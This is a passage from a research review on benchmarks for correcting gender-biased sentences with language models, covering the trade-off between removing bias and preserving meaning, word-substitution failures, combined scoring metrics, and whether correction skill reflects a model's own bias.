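A sentence can report a biased claim without endorsing it. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' detection test, one Wikipedia passage said that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 flagged the passage as biased on the grounds that it stated an opinion as fact, but the passage only reported what the advertisement had said. The same mistake could do serious harm in gender debiasing. If an employee writes in a complaint, "My manager told me that women can't do this job", changing "women" to "some people" would remove the evidence of what the manager said.

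Historical statements raise a similar problem. "In 1900, only men could vote in British general elections" is true, and replacing "men" with "some people" would hide who was excluded. The CORGI-PM annotators kept the statement that the world "then belonged to the men", perhaps for the same reason. In their comment, they treat the sentence as needing an answer, although its narrator wanted a share of that world and may have been complaining.

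Cheng and colleagues, who won the 2025 competition, built a check for criticism into their detector. The model first identifies a group and the attribute that the sentence gives it. It then determines whether linking the two is biased, and finally whether the sentence supports or opposes the link. If the sentence opposes or questions the link, the model labels it unbiased. On the validation set, the detector's F1 score was 0.87, compared with 0.72 without this step-by-step reasoning. The comparison doesn't isolate the last step, so we don't know how much the check for criticism contributed.

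Checking for agreement doesn't show whether a claim is true. Women earn less than men on average in most countries, and people often say so to argue for equal pay. But in Cheng and colleagues' illustration, where the group is women and the attribute is a lower average income, the expected answer is that "women earn less" is a biased statement. A system that corrected the sentence to "some people earn less" would remove the group the argument is about.

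Removing gendered words can change what a sentence says when the text already makes a person's gender clear. Rarrick and colleagues tested GPT-4 on English translations that used gendered words only for people whose gender was specified in the original sentence, so it should have changed nothing. In a sentence about a man with something under his coat, GPT-4 wrote "their coat". The man is still a man, but the coat could now belong to someone else. GPT-4's neutral output was correct for between 80% and 88% of these sentences from Turkish, Finnish and Hungarian, but for only 53% of those from Persian. If changes like "their coat" counted as acceptable, all four figures would be between 91% and 95%. Most of the errors were therefore fairly mild, although about a third of those in the Turkish set involved nouns, such as changing "man" to "person".

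Scoring rules differ on whether removing a known gender is a mistake. For ProText, Kotek and colleagues forbid adding a gendered pronoun or changing someone's gender, but they don't list removing it. The English pronoun tests require its removal, and removing it barely changes similarity scores. Writers sometimes leave out a person's sex on purpose because it is irrelevant, so banning removal in every case would also be wrong. A reasonable rule would be to keep a stated gender unless the instructions ask for its removal, and to count its loss as an error whenever the rest of the text depends on it.

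### Is the instruction contradictory?

When a sentence makes a biased claim, it seems impossible to remove the bias and keep the meaning. If so, the joint success rate on such sentences must be zero, unless partial removal or partial preservation counts as success.

This objection hardly applies to generic pronouns and only partly to descriptions. It applies most to sentences that express a belief or norm, which make up most of CORGI-PM's biased sentences. Many of these also have another label or contain other material that an editor could correct, so the number with no good correction at all is probably smaller. The competition's wording also allows a system to "mitigate" bias, so a milder sentence could count as a success even if some bias remained. There are four main responses to what is left of the objection.

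One standard is to keep only the content that isn't about gender. This works well for "his laptop", but removing "women" from "Women can't park" leaves no complete claim. The human revision in Singh and colleagues' corpus, which refers to "some individuals", preserves only the topic. Preserving the topic may be enough for a writer who wants something harmless to publish, but it is a much weaker standard than preserving the meaning.

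Another approach is to keep the assertion and change its connotation. For example, the system built by Pryzant and colleagues changed "exposed as" to "described as" in the headline "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician". The verb "exposed" presupposes that the accusation is true. The edited headline still reports the accusation but no longer endorses it.

Even this kind of edit changes meaning somewhat. Pryzant and colleagues asked people to rate how much the meaning had changed, from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different). The Wikipedia editors' own corrections averaged 1.13, although each changed or deleted only one word. Agreement among the raters was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33), so the exact figure is doubtful, but it is well above zero.

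The two systems they developed show the same tension between bias and meaning:

| Texts | First system: bias | First system: meaning changed | Second system: bias | Second system: meaning changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | −0.467 | 0.996 | −0.423 | 0.758 |
| Political books and magazines | −0.509 | 0.882 | −0.184 | 0.501 |
| News headlines | −0.511 | 1.169 | −0.393 | 0.752 |
| Donald Trump's speeches | −0.563 | 1.052 | −0.127 | 0.757 |

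A more negative bias score means raters saw a bigger reduction in bias. On all four kinds of text, the first system reduced bias more and also changed the meaning more. But larger changes in meaning didn't always come with larger reductions in bias. In the Wikipedia test, some older systems changed the meaning more than either of these two systems without reducing bias any further. The first system was also less fluent, so poor writing may explain part of the trade-off.

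A presupposition may also be true. If a newspaper had proved its case against a politician, "described" would understate what happened. Pryzant and colleagues therefore suggest adding fact-checking to such systems. A system that corrects gender bias would need to know whether "his" refers to an actual man.

Ma and colleagues (2020) go further in *PowerTransformer* and explicitly give up on fully preserving meaning. They want to correct stories that portray women as passive, for example by changing "Mey daydreamed about being a doctor" to "Mey pursued her dream to be a doctor". They argue that a system has to be able to change the underlying events, since otherwise it may only paraphrase the bias. They still count other changes of meaning as mistakes.

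PowerTransformer hides the verbs that show how much agency a character has, meaning the capacity to act on purpose. It then fills the gaps, raising the probability of verbs that have the requested level of agency. It changed "Allie was failing science class" to "Allie was taking science class", which makes Allie more active but removes the information that Allie was failing. It also changed "Darla wanted a soft drink" to "Darla ordered a soft drink", which adds an action that wasn't in the original.

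These changes barely show up in the automatic scores. On the development set, the boost raised the share of sentences with the requested agency from 77% to 89%, while the average BERTScore against the source stayed at 0.96. When human raters compared the versions with and without the boost on test sentences, they more often thought the version without it preserved the meaning better. That version had left the sentence about Allie unchanged.

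Changing the meaning this way is defensible in fiction, because an author can decide that Darla ordered the drink. In a school report, it would be a false statement about Allie's marks. Even in fiction, the correction can overshoot. When Ma and colleagues applied it to the female characters in 767 film scripts, the women went from having less agency than the men to having more. Changing the connotation also does little for "Women can't park", which has no loaded verb to replace. Rewriting it as "Women find parking challenging" makes it more polite but expresses the same belief.

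The third response is to add a comment without rewriting the sentence. Only this response both keeps the writer's claim and challenges it. The comment makes sense as a margin note, where the reader can see that someone else wrote it. CORGI-PM puts it inside the corrected text, so the writer appears to state a belief and then denounce it. Under Cheng and colleagues' rule, the result might pass as unbiased because the passage as a whole now opposes the stereotype, but someone who quoted only the first sentence would still repeat the bias.

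Finally, a model could decline to rewrite the sentence and explain why. This seems the most honest answer when the sentence asserts a belief, perhaps with a separate comment or an offer to write a different claim. CORGI-PM's word-overlap scoring makes no allowance for refusals, so an explanation would score worse than copying the biased sentence without comment.

Systems could easily abuse the option to decline, so a test would also have to penalize declining when a correction is possible. In GATE X-E, GPT-3.5 answered "None" 41 times, including for "He has no capacity to be a teacher", where it only needed to change "He has" to "They have". If a benchmark mixed sentences like this with pure assertions and told systems that they could decline, a system that declined or rewrote every sentence would not score well.

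## How can real debiasing be told from word substitution?

A superficial correction changes the gendered words in a sentence but leaves the stereotype in place or easy to infer. For example, given the invented sentence "Like most women, she is too emotional to lead the team", a system that only neutralizes pronouns would write "Like most women, they are too emotional to lead the team", which keeps the claim about women. Deleting "Like most women" would reduce the bias more, even though "she" would stay, because the writer would then be criticizing one person rather than women in general.

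If the system deletes those words and also changes "she" to "they", the generalization is gone. Many readers will probably still picture a woman, though, because "too emotional" is a common complaint about women. Whether this correction is superficial depends on how much the sentence itself leads readers to picture a woman and how much they would have assumed anyway.

### Why swapping genders fails

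Gender swapping is the crudest kind of substitution. Zhang and colleagues print swapped versions of four CORGI-PM sentences next to the human corrections and call the swaps nonsensical, but the word fits only one of them well.

Swapping the gendered word turns "you are still a woman, even if you are strong" into "you are still a man, even if you are strong". There is no stereotype that men are weak, so the swapped sentence has no point. A list of word pairs could not have produced the human correction, which refers to moments of vulnerability, because the annotator first had to work out what "woman" implied.

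The other three swapped sentences make sense but mean something different. The one about golden high heels is no longer about women's fashion, although a man who could carry them off "at that time" would have been at least as modern as a woman who could. The team of men in STEM becomes a team of women, which is false. The complaint that some women define themselves in a submissive way becomes a complaint about men.

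Swapping can also reverse a claim. Writers following the annotation instructions in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) do this on purpose, turning "Men are better leaders than women" into "Women are better leaders than men". The pair is useful for measuring a model's bias, but using the second sentence as a correction would only replace a prejudice against women with one against men.

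Swapping works better when the aim is to balance a whole collection of training data, as it was for Lu and colleagues. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a more recent experiment in which pronouns were swapped in training documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. Models of two sizes then showed a smaller accuracy gap between sentences that fit the stereotype and those that went against it.

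### When substitution is the right correction

Replacing a word is enough when the bias is only in that word. Changing "fireman" to "firefighter" in a sentence about anyone who does the job leaves no stereotype behind. Wróblewska's *PolEval 2025 Task 2* describes a similar proofreading task for Polish, in which masculine forms are replaced with inclusive ones. Even in CORGI-PM, the annotator who changed "cleaning auntie" to "cleaner" didn't need to change anything else. A test that penalized all short edits would therefore reject many good corrections.

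Even a good substitution doesn't guarantee that readers will think of women and men equally. Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025), in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, tested this on language models with pairs of sentences, such as "The athletes were waiting on the steps" followed by "It was obvious that some of the…". They measured the probability of "men", "women" and "people" as the next word, then repeated the test with "sportsmen" and "sportswomen" in place of "athletes".

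After neutral nouns, Qwen 2.5, the largest model tested, gave "men" about three times the probability of "women". In the singular, "he" was more than eight times as likely as "they". A German model favored "Männer" (men) after every form of the noun, including the feminine, but replacing the masculine form with inclusive forms did raise the probability of "Frauen" (women) and "Personen" (persons).

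The preference for "men" after "athletes" comes from the model, and an editor can't remove it by rewording the sentence. It may also matter less than we would expect from the probabilities. When the English models continued the text freely and referred back to the same people, they nearly always kept the gender of the first sentence, including when it was neutral.

### How often do models correct superficially?

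There is no good estimate of how often models substitute words without removing the bias. Zhang and colleagues remark that Davinci changed only pronouns and adjectives, but they give no counts. Their own annotators used pronoun replacement and adjective replacement as two of their three main methods, so these edits can be right. But most of the biased sentences in CORGI-PM express a belief or norm, which a new pronoun would seldom correct, so many of Davinci's edits were probably superficial. Even so, raters found its outputs slightly less biased than those of two of the three fine-tuned models.

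Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan provide better evidence because they read and classified all 47 outputs of their counter-narrative system. Every output began with "People of all gender identities". In five of them (11%), the system neutralized the subject but kept the negative claim, as with "Boys are careless". Another 11 replaced the trait with a closely related one. For example, "Girls are naive" became "People of all gender identities possess innocence and vulnerability." If all 16 count as superficial, the share is 34%.

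That figure is weak evidence about other systems. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan used a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and steered it towards inclusive language by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations during generation, which may explain why every output began the same way.

### Gender that remains after the words are gone

Researchers who tried to remove bias from word embeddings met a similar problem. The usual method measured a word's bias as its component along the direction from "she" to "he", the same direction that Zhang and colleagues later used to find candidate sentences. It then removed that component from words such as "nurse", so that they were no closer to "she" than to "he".

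Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this debiasing mostly hid the bias. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and used a program to sort them into two groups by similarity, without using gender labels. The groups matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time after debiasing, compared with 99.9% before. With a second debiasing method, tested the same way, the match fell to 85.6%.

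Gonen and Goldberg studied representations inside a model, not texts that people read, so their work is only an analogy for sentence correction. It suggests a similar test for texts, which is to remove the gendered words and check whether a classifier can still predict the person's gender from the remaining text.

How well a classifier can still predict gender after explicit indicators are removed depends heavily on the texts. *TaCo* (2023) reports an experiment on about 400,000 biographies, in which a classifier predicted gender with 99% accuracy from the full text and 90% after explicit gender indicators were removed. Biographies mention people's occupations, which probably helps the classifier a good deal. Cleaning can also miss plain statements of gender. In *Bias in Bios* (2019), the researchers deleted the person's first name and 11 pronouns and titles, which would leave words such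 as "actress" and "husband".

Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, found much less remaining information about gender in 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anesthesiology programme. They used a longer word list and changed every masculine word to its feminine counterpart, so all the applicants appeared to be women. Their best classifier was then right 63% of the time, which is less accurate than labelling every letter "male", because 69% of the letters were for men. The letters still contained some information about gender, since the classifier labelled 40% of those for women as female but only 26% of those for men.

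Alexander and colleagues then masked the nouns, verbs and adjectives that seemed to reveal gender most and retrained the classifiers. The macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for women and men) of one classifier, Llama 2, fell from 0.561 to 0.408. They present this as evidence that the model had relied on those words. But its accuracy rose to 69.0%, which is the share of letters for men, and a classifier that labels every letter "male" gets the same macro F1 score of 0.408. Llama 2 had apparently stopped distinguishing between the letters, so its score can't show how much information about gender was left.

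Text can reveal a person's gender without being biased. Words that pointed to men included "military" and "combat", and words that pointed to women included "humanitarian" and "delightful". "Delightful" may well reflect how people write about women, but a letter should be able to mention that an applicant served in combat. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that removing such cues would hide applicants' good qualities and important experiences. A correction test that required gender to be unpredictable would reward removing this information.

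### Designs that could expose substitution

A benchmark could include sentences that no word swap can correct. *Thinking Fair and Slow* (2024) contains a good candidate: "We shouldn't lower our standards just to hire more women." The sentence implies that women are less qualified. Changing "women" to "men" makes the same implication about men, and changing it to "people" makes the sentence about hiring in general. To find more such items, researchers could run a simple substitution program on every source sentence, have people judge the results, and select the sentences that the program never corrects.

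Success rates for each type of bias would also help, because a system that only substitutes words should do well on generic pronouns and badly on beliefs. Error counts alone can mislead, since they also depend on how common each type is. Cheng and colleagues examined 50 errors from their classification system and found that 38% involved stereotyped descriptions, 36% beliefs and norms, and 26% activities and careers. They conclude that descriptions are harder for models. But the labels in CORGI-PM's validation set are split in almost the same way (38%, 35% and 27%), so all three types may have been about equally hard for the system.

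Control sentences can catch systems that replace gendered words wherever they appear, provided the controls contain gendered words that should stay, as in the sentence about John and his laptop. Neutral sentences can catch systems that add gender. Kotek and colleagues found that models did so even for nouns without a clear stereotype, such as "healthcare worker", and more often assumed a man. Controls measure whether a system can identify which sentences need editing, which is a different skill from editing them well. In the translation tests from *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, models could recognize when neutral wording was appropriate but couldn't consistently produce it.

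Raters who don't see the source can judge the output as an ordinary reader would. A rater who has just read the source sentence "Like most women, she is too emotional" may give a system credit for changing the pronoun, or may read the old stereotype into a good correction. But without the source, a rater can't judge whether the correction kept the meaning or whether a stated gender is a fact. Piergentili and colleagues make the same criticism of automatic neutrality classifiers. The solution is to have one group rate bias from the output alone and another compare the output with the source.

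The table shows which tests use these four designs.

| Test | Items no swap can correct | Correction results by type of bias | Control sentences | Bias raters who don't see the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORGI-PM and NLPCC 2025 | Yes, mixed with the rest | No | No | Unclear |
| LT-EDI 2026 | Yes, in a separate subtask | One result per subtask | None reported | Not reported |
| English pronouns | No | Only one type | Yes, but easy | None reported |
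| German gender-fair forms | No | Only one type | Yes | Yes |
| Arabic | No | Only one type | Yes | None reported |
| French collective nouns | No | Only one type | None reported | None reported |

The entry for CORGI-PM's raters is unclear because Zhang and colleagues say only that the raters graded "without the information of the source". This could mean that the raters didn't see the biased sentence or that they didn't know who had written the correction. The German test qualifies because its volunteers rated each paragraph without seeing any other version of it.

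### Asking readers what they infer

Asking readers what they infer about the person described would be the most direct way to find a stereotype that is no longer explicit, but none of these tests includes that step. The simplest question is about the person's gender. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), a small model labeled the subject of each story as male, female or neither. On 9,600 stories written for a stated gender, its label matched that gender 90.5% of the time. Counting pronouns would have been less reliable, because 15.9% of the stories were in the first person and contained no gendered pronouns.

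When a language model is asked to guess a person's gender, its answers need a baseline, because unrelated details can change them. In *Guilt by Association* (2026), nine models guessed the gender of a person in a short scene. They answered "female" 14.2% of the time in the control scenes, and 34.8% of the time when the scene also contained something associated with women but unrelated to the person. A correction that mentions such a thing in passing could therefore look stereotyped when it isn't. The best comparison is between the source, the system's output and a human correction of the same sentence.

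Human readers also infer gender from many cues. CORGI-PM's annotators changed "handsome" to "good-looking", assuming the new word is neutral. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) notes that research has mostly examined labels such as occupations and pronouns, and that seemingly objective descriptions may carry gender associations too.

It would be better to test for the stereotype itself. *Thinking Fair and Slow* has a model write a text, state the stereotype it implies, and then use that statement to write a less biased version. A benchmark could adapt the middle step. A person would write down each source's implication once, such as "women are less qualified than men", and readers would judge whether the output still implies it. This would catch "Like most women, they are too emotional" without penalizing a letter that mentions military service.

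### Combining bias and meaning in one score

A test with good separate measures of bias and meaning still has to combine them. The joint success rate is highest when the same sentences fail on both counts and lowest when different ones do, which is why a system with 80% on both measures can have a joint rate anywhere from 60% to 80%. In general, if $b$ is the share of outputs without bias and $m$ is the share that keep the meaning, the joint success rate $j$ lies between these limits:

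$$\max(0,\; b + m - 1) \;\le\; j \;\le\; \min(b,\, m)$$

Separate averages therefore narrow down the joint success rate much only when at least one is very high or very low. If both are 95%, the joint rate must be between 90% and 95%, but if both are 50%, it could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. Each further requirement widens the range. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan's system scored 80% on three criteria in the LT-EDI rewriting subtask. If those scores were shares of sentences, between 40% and 80% of its outputs met all three.

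If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, a system that removed bias from 80% of sentences and preserved meaning in 80% would do both in 64%. In sentence correction, the true figure may well be lower because different sentences fail for different reasons. An untouched sentence keeps its bias along with its meaning, while a drastic rewrite tends to lose both.

Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, showed that averaging each metric separately can be misleading. They built a deliberately useless system for converting between informal and formal English, which copied its input 40% of the time and otherwise returned a random sentence in the target style. They compared it with real systems on style, similarity to the source and fluency, first combining the three averages with a geometric mean (the cube root of their product).

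They then multiplied the three scores for each sentence $x$ before averaging over the test set $X$:

$$J = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \text{style}(x) \times \text{similarity}(x) \times \text{fluency}(x)$$

Style and fluency are either 0 or 1, so an output that fails on either gets nothing.

| System | Style | Similarity | Fluency | Geometric mean of averages | Combined per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
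| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| Translation-based system (2019) | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 45.5 |
| Human references | 93.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 83.8 |

The useless system narrowly beats the translation-based one on the geometric mean, but gets barely a third of its score when the three scores are combined for each sentence. If the three scores were unrelated from sentence to sentence, both systems would get about 20. The translation-based system does get about 20, but the useless one gets far less because it almost never gets both style and similarity right in the same sentence. Only three of the 23 earlier papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed combined scores for each sentence. *So Different Yet So Alike! Constrained Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2022) later adopted Krishna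 and colleagues' measure.

Using this formula unchanged would be a mistake in gender correction, because an output that changes the meaning by sending the engineers to a party would still get a nearly perfect similarity score. A yes-or-no judgement of meaning, like the one in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, avoids this problem, and the average score is then the joint success rate.

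Joint scoring doesn't correct for a poor bias detector. A system that copied every biased sentence unchanged would have a joint success rate of 34% under the BERT detector trained on CORGI-PM, because the detector misses 34% of those sentences and an exact copy always keeps its meaning. A benchmark should therefore report joint rates for unchanged sentences and for a simple substitution program alongside those for real systems.

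The average of word-overlap scores that decided the NLPCC ranking can't distinguish debiasing from word substitution, because none of those scores measures bias. Plotting neutrality against similarity, as one could with the Italian results, is more useful because it separates systems that change too little from those that change too much. But each point is still a pair of averages. Counting the outputs in each of the four possible outcomes would give both averages and the joint rate.

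Those counts should also be reported separately for each type of bias. Suppose a test has 60 sentences with generic pronouns and 40 that express stereotyped beliefs. A substitution program that corrects 57 of the first group and two of the second has a joint success rate of 59%. A system that corrects 36 of the first and 24 of the second has a rate of 60%. The overall rates are nearly the same, although the substitution program corrects almost none of the stereotyped beliefs.

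## Does correcting sentences well show that a model is less biased?

A model that does well on a carefully designed correction test can repair biased sentences when asked, but it may still write stories full of stereotypes or treat women and men differently when it ranks job applications. Researchers sometimes conflate skill at editing with lack of bias.

Cheng and colleagues, who won the 2025 Chinese competition, start from the finding that language models often show gender bias because of imbalances in their training data. They present their training method as a debiasing framework that "mitigates gender bias in generated text". But the text they scored consists of corrections to other people's sentences. The competition didn't measure how the model writes about engineers or nurses in its own text, so the training may have improved its corrections without changing anything else.

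### Why a good editor can still be biased

A correction task gives the model a biased sentence and an instruction to correct it. When a model writes a story about a surgeon, it has neither, so the pronoun it picks will depend largely on its training text.

Simple programs also show that correcting sentences is a separate skill from being unbiased. In Sun and colleagues' test, English rules did almost all of the rewriting and used GPT-2 to settle ambiguous pronouns. That result doesn't show whether GPT-2 associates engineers with men.

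To make some corrections, a model may need to have learned the stereotype. A model that had never learned to associate mothers with childcare would have no basis for changing "kid-friendly for all the mothers working in the company".

*Do language models practice what they preach?* (Watson, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines how nine models' word choices change with the prompt, although it doesn't test correction. For sentences such as "Casey is a congressperson", it measures the probability of the neutral word as a share of the total for "congressperson", "congresswoman" and "congressman". Some prompts contained only the sentence, while others were explicitly about word choice. The models favoured neutral words more when the prompt included more about language. A correction prompt is also about language, so it would probably bring out more neutral wording than the same model uses elsewhere.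 The newest of the nine models was Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024.

Their other experiment suggests that the wording of a correction prompt matters too. When prompted for "correct" or "natural" language, the models used singular "they" about as rarely as when prompted to sound conservative. Results for nouns like "congressperson" were mixed. The same model might therefore add "he" when asked to correct a sentence but remove it when asked to make the sentence inclusive.

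According to *Man Made Language Models?* (2025), models consistently produce masculine generics when they answer everyday instructions. A benchmark made up only of correction tasks would not measure this.

### Does training on corrected text reduce bias?

Corrected sentences can also serve as training data. In *From Showgirls to Performers*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) tested whether training models on text that a program had made gender-neutral reduces their stereotyping.

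They first searched 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text for nouns with gendered parts, such as "spokesman" and "showgirl", and wrote a neutral replacement for each. With plurals, this gave 692 pairs. They then applied the replacements to a small collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia articles (about 514,000 tokens). In a second version of the collection, they also changed "he" and "she" to "they", using Vanmassenhove and colleagues' rewriter. They fine-tuned GPT-2, RoBERTa and Microsoft's PHI-1.5 on each version for one or three passes through the text, producing four new versions of each model.

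They measured bias in three ways. CrowS-Pairs gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model favours the stereotype, so 50 is ideal. RedditBias also compares paired sentences but reports a t-statistic that is negative when the model favours the stereotype. HONEST measures how often the model completes a sentence about a woman or a man with a hurtful word.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs before | CrowS-Pairs after | RedditBias before | RedditBias after | HONEST before | HONEST after |
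|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.87 | 54.20 to 54.96 | −1.28 | −2.01 to −0.77 | 0.140 | 0.101 to 0.124 |
| PHI-1.5 | 55.73 | 50.76 to 51.91 | −1.83 | −2.72 to −2.06 | 0.079 | 0.084 to 0.123 |
| RoBERTa | 60.15 | 49.04 to 56.32 | −0.50 | −2.62 to 0.22 | 0.035 | 0.012 to 0.044 |

Bartl and Leavy's 12 fine-tuned versions all improved on CrowS-Pairs, but 10 became more stereotyped on RedditBias, and on HONEST six improved and six got worse. Bartl and Leavy conclude that the training reduced stereotyping overall. They acknowledge that PHI-1.5 got worse on RedditBias and that bias measures often disagree. But their statement that the training can reduce bias on RedditBias for GPT-2 and RoBERTa relies on the best of four versions of each model.

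Some of the CrowS-Pairs gains are also small. The test has 262 gender pairs, so GPT-2's largest improvement is about seven pairs and RoBERTa's is about 29. No comparison model was trained on the same text without the replacements, so some of the change could come from the extra training itself.

In a follow-up, Bartl and colleagues retested the fine-tuned GPT-2 with their pairs of sentences about athletes and other groups. As a side effect, the training had made "they" so likely after a singular noun that it overrode gender the text had already stated, as in a sentence about a sportswoman. After neutral plurals such as "athletes", "men" was still more likely than "women" or "people". Bartl and colleagues suggest replacing fewer pronouns in the training text.

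Neither study tested whether the models could correct a sentence. The results are about corrected text as training material, so they don't show whether models that are better at correction are less biased.

### Removing stereotypes and keeping facts

Debiasing a model's internals poses much the same problem as correcting sentences, because removing gender can remove facts as well as stereotypes. *DIFAIR* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) is an early test for this. It has 2,506 sentences, each with one gendered word hidden. The rest of the sentence shows which gender is meant in 984 of them, but not in the other 1,522.

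For each sentence, the test takes the difference between the probabilities of the likeliest masculine word and the likeliest feminine word, ignoring which is larger. If $D_s$ is the average difference where the gender is settled and $D_n$ is the average where it isn't, the scores are:

$$\text{GSS} = D_s, \qquad \text{GNS} = 1 - D_n, \qquad \text{GIS} = \frac{2 \times \text{GSS} \times \text{GNS}}{\text{GSS} + \text{GNS}}$$

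GSS is meant to measure factual gender knowledge, GNS measures neutrality, and GIS combines them. Training BERT on gender-swapped text raised its neutrality score from 63.9 to 86.4 (out of 100) but lowered its factual score from 58.0 to 34.1, so the combined score fell from 60.8 to 48.9. Only three of the 15 combinations of model and debiasing method in the main results improved the combined score. A human annotator scored 93.9.

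However, the factual score ignores the direction of the difference, so it measures how strongly a model prefers one gender but not whether that gender is correct. A model that confidently called a queen "he" would get full marks. Zakizadeh and colleagues themselves attribute the debiased models' lower scores to reduced confidence.

*LFTF* (Qin, Ding and colleagues, 2025) avoids this flaw by subtracting points when the model prefers the wrong gender. Its bias score is the average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" after prompts like "The lifeguard laughed because". A second score, from −1 to 1, measures whether the model follows a hint such as "his" or "her" in the prompt.

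When they fine-tuned all of Qwen2.5-7B to close the gap, the bias score fell from about 0.33 to 0.01, but the hint score also fell, from 0.53 to less than 0.01, so the model had practically stopped using gender information. Their own method retrains only the part of the model they consider most closely linked to bias. It left more bias (about 0.10) but raised the hint score to 0.67. It also lowered accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 50% to 37%, which they call a slight decline. With Llama 3 8B, the same method lowered the hint score from 0.53 to 0.39.

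In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) try to protect factual gender directly. They give a model prompts about occupations such as "salesperson" and about people such as kings and queens, and look for directions in its internal vectors that vary with stereotypical or factual gender. They then change the model's weights to erase the directions linked to stereotypes, except those that also carry a lot of factual gender information.

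To measure the effect, they fit this equation to the model's pronoun choices:

$$y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b_0$$

Here $y$ is the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she". The ratings $x_s$ and $x_f$ describe how strongly a word is linked to a gender by stereotype and by definition, respectively, on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The coefficients $a_s$ and $a_f$ are the effects of these ratings on the model, and $b_0$ is the model's general preference for "he". Ideally, debiasing would bring $a_s$ to zero and leave $a_f$ unchanged.

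| Model | $a_s$ before | $a_s$ erasure only | $a_s$ with protection | $a_f$ before | $a_f$ erasure only | $a_f$ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 | 0.118 | 0.128 | 0.311 | 0.171 | 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 | 0.098 | 0.119 | 0.322 | 0.159 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.084 | 0.140 | 0.333 | 0.157 | 0.209 |

The full method reduced the effect of stereotypes by 45% to 51%, but it also reduced the effect of factual gender by 36% to 40%, so the phrase "keep factual gender" in the paper's subtitle is too generous. Protection helped most in Llama 2 13B, where it restored more than twice as much factual gender as stereotype. In Llama 3 8B, it restored slightly more stereotype than factual gender, so it did little more than undo part of the erasure.

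The results for Llama 2 13B also show that internal measurements can be misleading. In the layers that Limisiewicz and colleagues edited, their method removed about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype signal, yet about half of the stereotype's effect on pronouns remained.

In translation, the method reduced one bias and sometimes increased another. For English to Czech, debiasing a model reduced its accuracy gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical occupations from 26.3 points to 18.0, but increased its gap between men and women from 2.1 to 14.6. For German, the occupation gap fell from 30.5 to 22.6 and the gap between men and women hardly changed.

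A debiased model could be a worse editor, since it needs factual gender to recognize that "his laptop" should stay in a sentence about John. Limisiewicz and colleagues didn't test sentence correction, but running a correction benchmark before and after debiasing would be an easy way to find out. Tests of methods like theirs, which alter a model's weights, can be narrow. *BiasEdit* (2025) evaluates its method only on sentence-level examples and calls for tests on generated text.

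### Checking one score against another

A researcher could test whether models with high correction scores also do well on an established bias benchmark, but the result could depend on which benchmark they chose, because the established ones don't agree with one another.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) compared StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs on 19 versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, some of which had been debiased. If the two benchmarks measured the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order.

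| Version of the benchmarks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.325 |
| After removing or repairing faulty sentences | 0.447 |
| After also giving each type of stereotype equal weight | 0.667 |

The correlation on the original benchmarks is too weak to rule out chance. Even on the repaired benchmarks, a BERT model trained on gender-swapped text would seem unbiased if tested only on CrowS-Pairs, where it scored 49.5, almost exactly the ideal of 50, but it scored 61.5 on StereoSet.

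The benchmarks disagree partly because they cover different stereotypes. Roles and behaviour, such as who washes the dishes, make up 53.5% of the repaired CrowS-Pairs but 22.0% of StereoSet, which has more about personality and attitudes. The two benchmarks agreed well on personality traits (0.787) but poorly on roles and behaviour (0.303), so the difference in content can't fully explain the disagreement.

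The figure of 0.667 is uncertain. Only about 22 of the 187 repaired CrowS-Pairs items concern personality or physical characteristics, and equal weighting makes them count for half of the score. The 19 models also come from only a few families, so they provide less evidence than 19 independent models would.

The same difficulty would affect any comparison with correction scores. Suppose a study found a correlation of 0.3 between correction scores and CrowS-Pairs scores. This wouldn't show that correction is unrelated to bias, because the two original stereotype benchmarks agree with each other about as much. Nor would it show that correction is a good measure of bias, since larger models might do better on both tests for other reasons.

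A better study would keep the content the same and change only the task. Researchers could choose 50 occupations, have each model correct biased sentences about them, and then have it write short texts about the same occupations from prompts that don't mention gender. The same raters could judge both sets for stereotypes. If the models that corrected best also wrote with the fewest stereotypes, that would be evidence of a link, especially if it held among models of similar general ability.

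### Testing an editing tool

Sentence correction is worth testing even if it doesn't measure a model's general bias. Someone who wants a tool to proofread a job advertisement needs to know whether the tool finds the biased wording, fixes it and leaves the rest unchanged. A correction test measures this directly, whereas a CrowS-Pairs score would be of little help.

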